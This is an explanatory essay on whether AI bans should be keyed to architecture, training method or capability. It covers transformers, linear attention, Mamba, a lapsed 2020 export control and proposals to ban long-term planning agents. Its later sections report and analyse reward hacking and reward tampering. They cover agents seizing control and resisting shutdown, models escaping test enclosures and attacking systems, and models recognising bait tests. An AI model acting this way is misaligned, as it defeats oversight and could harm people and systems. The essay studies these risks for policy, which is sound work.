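# Bans on AI development defined by architecture or training method, and how new techniques outrun them

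## How a ban can be keyed to the way an AI system is built

Any law against some kind of AI development needs a trigger, a fact that decides whether the law covers a given project. In a method-defined ban, the trigger is the structure of the model, the algorithm that trains it, or the process that improves it. In a result-defined ban, the trigger is what the system can do or what its makers intend it to do, however they build it.

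American legislators proposed both kinds in the autumn of 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills against "artificial superintelligence", which they define by result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the term covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would instead forbid a process, by banning models that recursively self-improve. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Stan had not seen the bill and relied on CNBC's account of a summary, so the final wording may differ.

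A ban that names a method gives inspectors something to look for, but AI researchers keep changing their methods. The transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models, dates from 2017. A ban written in 2016 that listed the leading designs of the day would not have covered it.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed plan for calculating with them, called the architecture. The architecture arranges simple calculating units (neurons) in layers and determines which neurons pass their output to which others. Each weight sets the strength of a connection between two neurons. A training procedure sets the weights by running examples through the model, comparing its output with the correct output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error.

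Most of the strongest general-purpose models use the same architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that helps the model pick out the parts of its input that matter most, such as the words on which a sentence's meaning depends. Other architectures work without attention. For example, a convolutional network, long the usual choice for images, slides the same small filter across the whole picture. Developers choose the architecture before training begins, and the model's code shows which one they chose.

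The next step is pre-training, the first large training run. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers call the total number of arithmetic operations the training compute and count it in FLOP (floating-point operations). The result is a base model, which contains a lot of information about the world but is a poor assistant.

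Post-training turns a pre-trained model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a specific set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts its weights so that later attempts receive higher rewards. The reward may come from people's judgments of the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. Pre-training used to account for most progress in AI, but Bengio and colleagues find that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

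After training, developers wrap the model in other software, called scaffolding, which can give it a memory, a web browser or control of a computer. With such tools a model can work as an agent, a system that chooses a series of actions towards a goal. Whether something is an agent therefore depends partly on software that developers add after training, which will matter for any ban that uses the word "agent".

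A ban that applies to only one stage of development does not cover work at the others. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies may carry out different ones. Developers can also avoid much of the expense through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

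### What a ban can name

A method-defined ban can name a family of models, a training algorithm, or a process of improvement that runs from one model to the next. Legislators also use two triggers that do not concern method, training compute and capability. In practice, the five differ mainly in when somebody can find out whether the ban applies.

| Trigger | Question that decides the case | Earliest reliable answer |
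|---|---|---|
| Model family | Is the network a transformer? | Before training, from the model's code |
| Training algorithm | Does the training use RL? | Before training, from the training code |
| Process of improvement | Does an AI system change itself or build its successor? | Often only while the work is going on, from records of who or what did it |
| Training compute | How many operations does the training take? | Before training as an estimate, during training as a count |
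| Capability | What can the finished system do? | After training, from tests, and then with doubts |

Proposals of this kind have used training compute longer than any other criterion. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft treaty that would prohibit systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴, treating compute as a "proxy" for capability. The draft would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever their compute. The House version of the Sanders–Casar legislation also combines a compute threshold with a capability criterion, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would temporarily pause systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and permanently ban superintelligence. Neither the House bill nor its Senate counterpart has become law.

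Process triggers have become more common as companies hand more of their research to their own models. Khanna has since called for a treaty with China that would include global pauses on both recursive self-improvement and artificial general intelligence, according to EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI*. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that exceeds human capabilities, so his proposal covers both a process and a result. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a pause or ban but would still attach a legal consequence to recursive self-improvement. His November 2026 outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successors, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

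None of these proposals, as reported, forbids an architecture or a training algorithm by name. Some AI researchers have come closer with a proposal to ban long-term planning agents. To see how such wording would work, it helps to have a specimen that puts all three kinds of method into one sentence:

> No person may train a transformer by reinforcement learning to act as an agent, or build an AI system that improves itself.

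Nobody has put this clause before a legislature. It is short enough to take apart, and it reads much as a first draft might.

A project breaks the half of the rule before the comma only if it trains a transformer, uses RL to do so, and aims to produce an agent. Suppose a company uses RL to make its customer-service chatbot more polite. The chatbot may well be a transformer, but if it only answers questions and takes no actions, the company has done nothing illegal. The half after the comma has one condition and covers any AI system, transformer or not. The next three sections test the phrases "a transformer", "by reinforcement learning to act as an agent", and "improves itself" in turn.

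### The case for naming the method

Nobody can reliably predict before a training run what the finished model will be able to do. A larger run tends to produce a better model overall, but Bengio and colleagues report that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Tests after training do not reliably predict how a model performs or what risk it poses in the world, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests.

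This means no one can prove that a developer has broken a capability ban until the forbidden system exists. For many dangers that would be tolerable, since courts regularly deal with violations that have already happened. It is much less tolerable to people who fear that a superintelligent system would escape human control, because they think it may be too late to act by the time a test confirms the violation.

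Training code exists before the run begins and specifies the architecture explicitly. Code for reinforcement learning (RL) also has recognisable parts: a step in which the model produces attempts, a step that scores them, and an update that depends on the score. An inspector can read these, an expert can explain them to a court, and monitoring software in a data centre could perhaps look for some of them automatically. Code is less useful for identifying self-improvement because it looks much the same whether a person or an AI system wrote it, so an inspector would also need logs of the development work.

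A ban keyed to how a system is built can be enforced only if people outside the company can see how it was built, and at present few can. Bengio and colleagues report that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how developers build the most advanced models, especially those that companies use only internally. Such a ban would need a right of inspection, and Khanna's summary includes one, with independent auditors inside every frontier lab reporting directly to a new federal agency.

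Defining a ban by architecture or training method also gives developers fair warning. Under the House bill, people who recklessly breach certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. An engineer knows before she starts whether she is about to train a transformer by RL. She may not know whether the result will surpass human cognitive abilities across most fields, since informed people disagree about that even for existing systems. The libertarian magazine Reason objected, in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. An early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the banned abilities. Under that wording, a developer would have to guess how other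 people might later modify the model.

Compute limits also give fair warning, but compute measures the size of a training run, while much of the fear concerns a kind of system. Miotti calls the thresholds in his draft "imperfect proxies" and provides for review at least once a year, because better algorithms will let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute. He expected the thresholds to fall over time, but the House bill, three years later, sets one ten times higher. Nobody knows at what scale the danger starts, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone who worries mainly about goal-seeking agents, or about a research loop that outpaces its human supervisors, has some reason to name those things directly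 in a ban.

### Means and results

However easy they are to apply, method-defined bans have a basic weakness in what they forbid. They restrict how developers build a system in order to prevent dangers that come from what the system can do. The two are connected because today's most capable systems happen to be transformers that developers improve by RL. Researchers could change that without trying to evade the ban.

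Lawyers call a rule underinclusive when it misses cases that carry the harm it was written to prevent. For example, a laboratory might use an architecture other than the transformer to build an agent that can break into a power grid's control systems without human help. The harm would be as bad as anything the drafters of the sample clause had in mind, but the ban on training transformers would not cover it. The laboratory would break the law only if the agent also improved itself.

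A rule is overinclusive when it covers cases that don't involve the harm it is meant to prevent. Suppose a warehouse robot runs on a small transformer trained by RL, with a reward for each box it delivers undamaged and a penalty for each collision. The robot is an agent because it chooses a series of actions towards a goal, so it meets every condition in the first half of the clause. Its makers would be criminals even though the robot can only move boxes.

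The sample clause has both faults, and fixing one tends to worsen the other. If the drafters replace "transformer" with "any model", the clause covers the agent that attacks the power grid, but also many more robots and game-playing programs. They could instead limit the clause to systems that are capable across many domains. That would exempt the warehouse robot, but it would bring back the question about capability that naming a method was supposed to avoid.

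The two faults also differ in how a government would find out about them. Khanna's ban would last until federal guardrails exist and an agency approves the activity. An agency with a similar power under the sample clause could license the warehouse robot, whose makers have reason to apply. The makers of a system the ban misses would not apply, because the law already allows what they are doing, so a regulator may hear of it late, possibly from the damage it does. Compute limits are easier to keep current, since the House bill would let the head of its new department adjust the number every year. Updating a list of forbidden methods is harder because someone must first notice that a new method has become dangerous and then find words that describe it.

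## Banning a family of models

On 6 January 2020 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports of one kind of AI software, which it defined partly by the type of neural network used. The definition appears in *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a notice from the department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The restriction is a good test of the words "a transformer" in the sample clause because it wrote the name of an architecture into binding law shortly before a rival architecture arrived.

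The notice covered software "specially designed" to train a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network", meaning a convolutional network with many layers, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of data points located by coordinates, such as the output of a laser scanner. The software also had to do four things:

1. give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects such as vehicles or houses, in order to collect examples with and without the object of interest;
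2. even out differences of scale, colour and rotation among the examples that contain the object;
3. train a deep convolutional network to detect the object from all these examples;
4. use the trained network to find the object in geospatial images, by matching its "rotational pattern" with that of the examples.

Software that did only three of these things needed no licence under the rule. The definition specifies the type of network in its opening phrase, in the condition on training and in the condition on detection, so a program that used another kind of network would have failed all three parts.

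The rule required a licence rather than banning exports. Exporters had to apply before sending the software to any country except Canada, unless the export was for the US government, and officials decided case by case. The rule raises the same problem of definition as a ban, because an exporter has to know whether it covers her program. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, this was the first export control on dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses) written explicitly for a kind of AI software. A company also needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees working in the United States on a visa, even an employee who had written the code.

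Readers disagreed about how much the definition covered. Lawyers at Paul Hastings took the words "specially designed" as a sign that the department wanted to control only "small slivers of technology", Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported. Others feared that the definition would cover ordinary commercial products. In SPIE's *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, Jennifer Douris O'Bryan, who handles government affairs for the optics society, complained that the notice left key terms undefined, including "deep convolutional neural network". "Geospatial imagery" could mean pictures from satellites and drones, or it could include the road scans that cars collect for three-dimensional maps. Lawyers at Akin Gump asked about rooftop security cameras and panoramic phone videos, and whether matching a "rotational pattern" meant only recognising the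 same object from different angles, which may be a common feature of image recognition.

Both readings were reasonable, because requiring all four conditions to be met makes the rule narrow only if the terms are precise. Without precise terms, it is unclear how much the rule covers.

### How the rule ended

The department had used a temporary classification that lasts one year. It could extend the classification twice, by a year each time, if the US government had proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. To go beyond three years, an under secretary had to find that an extension served national security or foreign policy, and the department had to publish the finding.

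The Commerce Department used both extensions, in January 2021 and January 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the United States had submitted its proposal within the first year, but the Wassenaar states did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022) reports that the department planned to try again in 2022.

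The next full meeting took place in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 2022, five weeks before the control was due to expire. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) gives only examples of the new controls, including supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, but no software for analysing images. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023), a fuller source, wrote the decisions into American rules. It revised 14 entries on the US control list, none of which concerned geospatial software. The proposal evidently failed to win agreement that year, but neither document explains why.

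The control almost certainly lapsed on 6 January 2023. The June 2026 copy of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still lists the software, but gives that day as the date on which it moves to the residual category for goods that the control list does not name. The amendment history stops in January 2022, so the department added no further extension. The continued listing is little evidence that the control is still in force, because the same table still lists an epoxy whose date passed in November 2016.

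The control lapsed when its three years ran out and the other Wassenaar states had not adopted it. Nothing in these notices connects the lapse with a change in technology.

### The Vision Transformer

By then researchers could analyse pictures without a convolutional network. Nine months after the rule took effect, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) had presented a different kind of network for this, the Vision Transformer, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*.

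The small filters of a convolutional network build in the assumption that nearby pixels belong together. The Vision Transformer has far fewer such assumptions built in. It cuts the picture into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels, converts each square into a list of numbers, and passes the lists to a standard transformer as if they were the words of a sentence. Attention lets every square draw on every other square from the first layer onwards. The network has to learn nearly everything else about how pictures are laid out from examples.

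It therefore needs a lot of training data. After training on ImageNet, a public collection of 1.3 million pictures, the new networks scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. After training on 303 million pictures that Google held privately, they scored slightly above the convolutional networks. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured compute in core-days, the number of cores on Google's TPU chips multiplied by the days of training.

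| Network | Family | Accuracy on ImageNet | Core-days of pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, largest version | Transformer | 88.55% | 2,500 |
| Vision Transformer, next size down | Transformer | 87.76% | 680 |
| Noisy Student | Convolutional | 88.4% | 12,300 |
| BiT-L | Convolutional | 87.54% | 9,900 |

The largest Vision Transformer slightly outperformed the best convolutional network using about a fifth of the compute. A smaller one slightly beat BiT-L, which was trained on the same private images, using about a fifteenth of BiT-L's compute. The researchers acknowledged that some of the reduction in compute may come from differences in the training procedure. On a group of smaller tasks that included satellite images, the best transformer and the best convolutional network performed about equally well.

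A program could have the interface that the 2020 rule described and even out scale, colour and rotation in the same way, but use a Vision Transformer instead of a convolutional network. An intelligence service could use it for the same work, but its maker would have needed no licence under this entry, which covered only programs that trained convolutional networks. The rule had become underinclusive without anyone needing to try to get round it, as the Google team was working on general image recognition.

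The department extended the rule twice after the Vision Transformer appeared and left the wording unchanged each time. In its 2022 notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the change "merely technical", since it only moved the expiry date. International agreement would also have come too late. Wassenaar plenaries usually take place at the end of the year, so even without the pandemic, delegates would have discussed convolutional networks a few weeks after the Vision Transformer became public.

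It is less clear whether the gap mattered in practice while the rule was in force. *SatVision-TOA* (2024), a paper about a transformer for satellite data, describes convolutional networks as the default for image tasks until recently. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025) wrote that researchers had still not compared the two families broadly on high-resolution satellite images. They tested eleven object detectors, five that use transformers and six that are convolutional, on three public collections of overhead images, and reported state-of-the-art results with transformers.

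The published scores they list for ordinary photographs show a wider gap. CO-DETR, a detector that uses transformers, scored 64.1 on a standard accuracy measure, while the best convolutional detectors scored about 51. CO-DETR has more than twice as many parameters as the largest of those, so the gap may not be due to architecture alone. It also dates from 2023, after the control had lapsed. The loophole in the definition appeared within a year, but little software probably escaped the control through it before the rule expired.

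### Networks that mix two families

A pure Vision Transformer is easy to classify, but many working detectors combine convolutional and transformer parts, and the 2020 notice gave no guidance on how to treat them.

Hurt and colleagues met the same difficulty when they sorted their eleven detectors into two groups. They counted a whole network as a transformer if any stage of it was one. That convention works for a research paper but would give odd results if used to interpret the export rule. The detector DETR, for example, first passes the picture through ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, and then passes the result to a transformer. Under the convention, DETR is a transformer and falls outside the rule, although a program that trains it also trains a deep convolutional network. An official could just as reasonably have adopted the opposite convention, under which any deep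 convolutional stage brings the whole program under the rule.

| Network | What it consists of | Covered if a deep convolutional part is enough? | Covered only if convolutional throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Convolutions that imitate the operations of a transformer | Yes | Yes |
| DETR | Convolutional network, then transformer | Yes | No |
| Hybrid Vision Transformer | Convolutional features, then transformer | Yes | No |
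| Swin with Faster R-CNN | Transformer, then a detector that uses convolutions | Arguable | No |
| Pure Vision Transformer | Transformer on squares of the picture | No | No |

The choice of convention settles the two middle cases, DETR and the hybrid. The Swin combination would need a second decision, about how many convolutional layers make a network "deep". ConvNeXt uses only convolutions, so it counts as convolutional on any reading, but its designers chose those convolutions to reproduce what makes transformers work. If a future law banned transformers because of something they do especially well, ConvNeXt might do some of the same thing and remain lawful.

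Even the pure Vision Transformer contains a convolution. It turns the squares of a picture into lists of numbers by multiplying every square by the same learned table, which is mathematically the same as sliding one filter across the picture in steps as wide as a square. This one layer does not make the model a deep convolutional network, but a rule covering "any network that contains a convolution" would accidentally include it because of a step its designers regard as preparation.

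### One calculation with two names

The sample clause forbids training "a transformer", but the boundary is unclear even for models that aren't mixtures, because some single calculations belong to two families. For instance, researchers have proved that an attention layer with enough parallel copies of its mechanism can reproduce any convolutional layer. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) mentions that result and adds a new one about recurrent neural networks.

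A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads its input one piece at a time. It keeps a set of numbers, called its state, as a memory and updates them after each piece. Its output depends only on the current piece and the state, so it never has to look back at earlier input. A transformer seems to work quite differently, because its attention mechanism goes back over the whole text each time.

The attention step runs as follows. For each word (strictly, for each token, which may be part of a word) the model computes three lists of numbers, the query q, the key k and the value v. To produce its output at position t, it compares the query of that word with the key of every word so far, which gives a similarity score for each. The output is the average of the values, weighted by those scores:

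> outputₜ = [sim(qₜ, k₁)v₁ + … + sim(qₜ, kₜ)vₜ] ÷ [sim(qₜ, k₁) + … + sim(qₜ, kₜ)]

In the original transformer, the score is an exponential, sim(q, k) = exp(q·k ÷ √D), where D is the length of the lists q and k. Engineers call this softmax attention. The model must compare each new word with all the earlier ones, so the work for a whole passage grows with the square of its length.

Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a simpler score, φ(q)ᵀφ(k). Here φ is a fixed function that turns a list of numbers into a list of positive numbers, and the raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and the products added up. The query φ(qₜ) now appears as a factor in every term of the upper sum, so it can move outside the brackets:

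> φ(qₜ)ᵀφ(k₁)v₁ᵀ + … + φ(qₜ)ᵀφ(kₜ)vₜᵀ = φ(qₜ)ᵀ[φ(k₁)v₁ᵀ + … + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ]

What remains inside the brackets is a table of numbers that does not depend on the query at all. Call it Sₜ. When the next word arrives, the model only has to add one term to the old table:

> Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ

The denominator works the same way, with its own running total zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ), so the output is φ(qₜ)ᵀSₜ divided by φ(qₜ)ᵀzₜ.

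An example with single numbers in place of lists shows that the attention formula and the running totals give the same output. The first word has φ(k₁) = 1 and v₁ = 10, the second has φ(k₂) = 3 and v₂ = 20, and the second word's query gives φ(q₂) = 2. The attention formula scores the two words at 2 × 1 = 2 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the output is (2 × 10 + 6 × 20) ÷ (2 + 6) = 17.5. With running totals, S₂ = 1 × 10 + 3 × 20 = 70 and z₂ = 1 + 3 = 4, so the output is (2 × 70) ÷ (2 × 4) = 17.5.

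S and z stay the same size however long the text becomes, and the model can discard each word once it has updated them, so it fits the description of a recurrent network. It also still uses attention, with queries, keys and values, inside the usual layers of a transformer. Katharopoulos and colleagues call the design a "linear transformer". During training, they compute all positions of a text in parallel, as with any transformer, but the finished model runs as a recurrent network when it writes. An inspector would find the attention formula in the training code, but the finished product's code might instead contain a loop that updates a memory.

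If a laboratory trained such a network by RL to act as an agent, a prosecutor could argue that it is a transformer because its makers' name for it includes that word, and the defence could cite the paper's title to argue that it isn't.

A legislature could define the banned family narrowly, as models that use softmax attention. The rewriting above does not work in practice for softmax, because the function φ that corresponds to the exponential would produce infinitely long lists. The definition would therefore reflect a real technical difference, but a developer could avoid the ban with a small change to one function, and nothing suggests that this change would alter how dangerous the system is. In experiments on image generation and speech recognition, Katharopoulos and colleagues found that the linear version could match the standard one while predicting very long sequences up to 4,000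 times faster. Those tasks were modest by the standards of today's language models, and the result does not prove that linear attention would do as well at that scale.

A broad definition would count as a transformer any model that uses the general attention formula, with any similarity score that is never negative. Statisticians have used the same weighted average since the 1960s to fit curves to scattered points, a method called kernel smoothing. A law that relied on the formula alone would classify this method as a transformer. To avoid this, drafters would have to add conditions, such as that the queries, keys and values come from learned weights and that the layers are stacked. A new design could fall outside the definition by differing on any one of these conditions.

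### State-space models, hybrids and diffusion

Linear attention still has the word "transformer" in its usual name. State-space models do not. Their basic form comes from control engineering, where a system's current state depends on its previous state and the latest input:

> hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ

Here x is the input, h is the state, and A and B are tables of numbers learned in training. In Mamba, a well-known design from 2023, parts of this update depend on the input, so the input affects what the model remembers and what it lets fade. Mamba never compares a query with the keys of earlier words. A Mamba model is therefore not a transformer under any ordinary definition, and a laboratory that used RL to train one to act as an agent would not break the first half of the sample clause.

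The update for linear attention, Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + φ(kₜ)vₜᵀ, has the same form as Mamba's. The model keeps the old state unchanged and adds something computed from the new word, which is the case where Mamba's A multiplies the old state by one. Drafters who widened "transformer" to cover linear attention because of its running state would have no principled way to leave Mamba out. Their definition would also cover older recurrent networks and, on a literal reading, some of the filters that engineers use to track aircraft. If they instead counted only linear attention as a transformer, because of its queries and keys, the ban would cover it but not Mamba, even though the two have very similar mathematics.

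Hybrids make this a practical question, because developers can use attention in some layers and a state-space update in others. The convention that Hurt and colleagues used for detectors would count any such model as a transformer, however few attention layers it had. That rule gives a definite answer, but it also means that a single layer out of dozens might decide whether an engineer has committed a crime, even if removing it would hardly change what the system can do. A rule based on proportions, such as half the layers, would lead to disputes about how to count them.

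Diffusion language models show another way that a ban defined by a model family can go wrong. Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time. A diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or noise and improves all of it over a series of passes, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. Diffusion models are a new family in how they produce output, but the network that does the computing at each pass is often a transformer, and the sample clause would then cover the model. A ban on "models that predict the next word", which a legislator might easily write as a description of a chatbot, would miss it.

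A ban that named transformers would still cover most leading systems today. In five years, that may no longer be true if one of these alternatives replaces the transformer. In one example, the geospatial rule, the rival design was public within nine months but took several years to become common in the regulated field.

### What a broader name costs

Supporters of method-defined bans can reasonably reply that the 2020 rule went wrong because it named one type of neural network instead of neural networks in general. A notice that said "neural network" would have covered the Vision Transformer from the day Google's researchers published it. It would also have covered every mixture in the table above, and nobody would have needed a convention for sorting them.

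Dropping "deep convolutional" from that rule would also have added little beyond programs that did the same job with different mathematics, because the other conditions already confined the rule to software that people use to mark objects in geospatial images and train a detector to find more of them. The complaints about overreach from SPIE and Akin Gump mostly concerned "geospatial" and "rotational", so the narrower name for the network did not address them. If anything, the rule should have defined the software's purpose more narrowly and its architecture more broadly.

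It would still have had one weakness, because the conditions on rotation also describe a technique. A detector that learned to recognize rotated objects from more examples, without a separate step to even out rotation, would have served the same purpose but fallen outside the definition, whatever name the definition used for the network.

If the sample clause forbade training "a neural network" by RL to act as an agent, it would cover the linear transformer, Mamba, every hybrid and every diffusion model. But its other conditions don't concern danger, so, unlike the geospatial conditions, they could not keep the scope narrow. The clause would also cover many more harmless robots and game-playing programs, as it would if "any model" replaced "transformer". It would still be unclear whether some brain-inspired designs count as neural networks.

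Combining the broad name with a minimum amount of training compute would exempt the small robots and games. But a change of architecture can undermine that minimum too. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the smaller Vision Transformer roughly equalled a leading convolutional network with a fifteenth of the training compute. A regulator who had set the minimum just below what the best convolutional networks needed would have exempted that Vision Transformer.

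Numerical limits are at least easy to revise. In the same 2022 decisions that left out geospatial software, the Wassenaar states raised a limit on the speed of high-performance computers from 15 to 24 units, because manufacturers would soon be able to exceed the old limit without new technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security could make this change by editing a figure in two entries of its list. But that change loosened a restriction, whereas each cut in a compute minimum for dangerous AI would extend the ban to developers who had been acting lawfully the day before.

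Drafters could also keep the family name and add "or any equivalent architecture". This would probably cover the linear transformer and might cover Mamba. But "equivalent" could refer to the mathematics, the test scores or the danger, and the choice affects which architectures are banned. Linear attention is mathematically equivalent to a recurrent network, and it matched softmax attention on a few tasks although the two calculations differ. An equivalence clause would also remove the fair warning that naming a method was meant to give engineers. An engineer would have to predict how a court would compare her network with a transformer, and under penalties like those in the House bill, she could go to prison for guessing wrong.

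## Banning reinforcement learning on agents

Architecture is a poor guide to danger because designs with different names can perform the same tasks. The next words of the sample clause, "by reinforcement learning to act as an agent", are closer to what people fear. Some researchers argue that a capable enough agent trained by RL to collect reward would have a reason to take control away from people.

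Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued for a ban in the journal *Science* in April 2024. They wrote that "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs", or long-term planning agents. The passage is quoted in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), where Cohen was a research fellow. They also called for strict controls on the resources that developers need to build such agents.

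### Why an agent might seize its own reward

Cohen went through the reasoning in September 2024 on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy. It draws on an earlier paper that he wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, about an agent that meets these conditions:

1. It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally under uncertainty, so it gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
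3. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the equipment that delivers its reward would bring high reward.
4. Experimenting with that equipment is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking over human infrastructure.

An AI office assistant might be trained on a score that its supervisor types in after every task. The agent could infer that reward comes from pleasing the supervisor or from whatever number reaches the machine. Its history fits both explanations, because the number has always come from the supervisor. If the agent can write the number itself, it needs only one attempt to find out which is right. If the second is, controlling the number brings more reward than office work, and the supervisor becomes a threat because she could switch the agent off. Cohen expects such an agent to keep using energy to make an interruption less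 likely. Because that probability never reaches zero, the agent always has a use for more energy, and he thinks human extinction would be a likely side effect.

Whether an agent does better by tampering with its scoring system depends heavily on its time horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 points per task, while seizing the scoring system takes as long as ten tasks, earns nothing during that time, and yields 1 point per task afterwards. An agent that counts only its next 20 tasks does better by working honestly, with 16 points against 10. An agent that counts its next 1,000 does better by seizing the system, with 990 points against 800, and would still do better on average if the attempt had a one-in-seven chance of failing and leaving it with nothing. These numbers are invented, but any similar set has a break-even point, here 50 tasks, beyond which tampering earns more points.

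The third condition is the most doubtful. Cohen finds it much less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them pleasant experiences. He thinks it holds for capable RL agents because an agent that considers many hypotheses about where reward comes from should do better in a complicated world. But his argument applies to agents that maximise reward, and RL training is not guaranteed to produce them. A model that earned high scores by doing its tasks well may simply have acquired the habit of doing tasks well.

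Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company deliberately trained one of its models on 80 flawed RL environments. An RL environment is a practice task with its tools and scoring rule. In these 80, earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. Engineers call such cheating reward hacking, which means getting the reward in a way that the trainers did not intend (Fortune, 2026).

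The resulting model strongly pursued high scores. In simulated tests it broke out of its enclosure, attacked other organisations' systems, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several models that Anthropic sells. RL can therefore produce a system that pursues the score itself, as Cohen's argument requires. However, the models Anthropic sells also went through RL, mostly in environments that Anthropic had checked, so the algorithm alone did not produce the behaviour. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so the trained model might have behaved differently on real computers.

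### Why a test may not settle the question

Nobody would need to ban a whole class of agents if a regulator could test whether an agent would escape control. But CHAI's note says a real test would have to give the agent a real opportunity to escape, which it might take. Testers could offer a fake opportunity instead. Cohen thinks this would work until an agent recognised the deception, and would then fail at once, because an agent that knows it must pass a test to be released has a reason to behave well. He imagines years of successful research on such tests, with hundreds of papers, none of it relevant to the first agent that recognises the deception.

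Developers now use tests of this kind. OpenAI reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it placed bait in simulated hacking tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems when the task was too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of tests, while its successor, Astra, never did. OpenAI takes this as one sign that Astra respects limits, and it may be right. On Cohen's argument, though, a model that recognises bait could also score zero, and that explanation becomes harder to rule out as models improve.

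Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, so test results depend partly on what a model believes about the test. Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during evaluations that their instructions described as simulated. According to the company's preliminary investigation, when the models saw evidence of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted it in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

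Cohen and his colleagues conclude that governments should forbid developers from building agents that could escape human control and cannot be validly tested. They do not claim that every such agent would be dangerous. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that some long-term planning agents would, in theory, be "not only benign but magnificent", but that nobody yet understands how to make one. He would relax the rules as the science improved.

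### Why the proposal names planning

The definition covers an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. An RL agent with a long horizon is the central example, but Cohen had reasons not to name the class "reinforcement learning".

Some RL agents do not plan far ahead. Cohen once proposed a design called Boxed Myopic AI, in which an agent talks to a person in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives during the conversation. When the person presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens. Events outside cannot affect that reward, so the agent has no incentive to influence them. Cohen admits that such an agent could not interact quickly with the economy, which would put off most businesses. A ban on RL would forbid this design even though it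 removes the incentive the ban is meant to address.

Other systems plan without any RL. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes agents in which separate software breaks a task into parts, has a language model attempt each part, and searches for the best sequence. In Monte Carlo tree search, for example, the software tries many possible continuations of a plan and spends more effort on the promising ones. The language model could be one trained only to imitate text. The sample clause would not cover such an agent, but the definition in *Science* does, because the search is an algorithm designed to produce plans.

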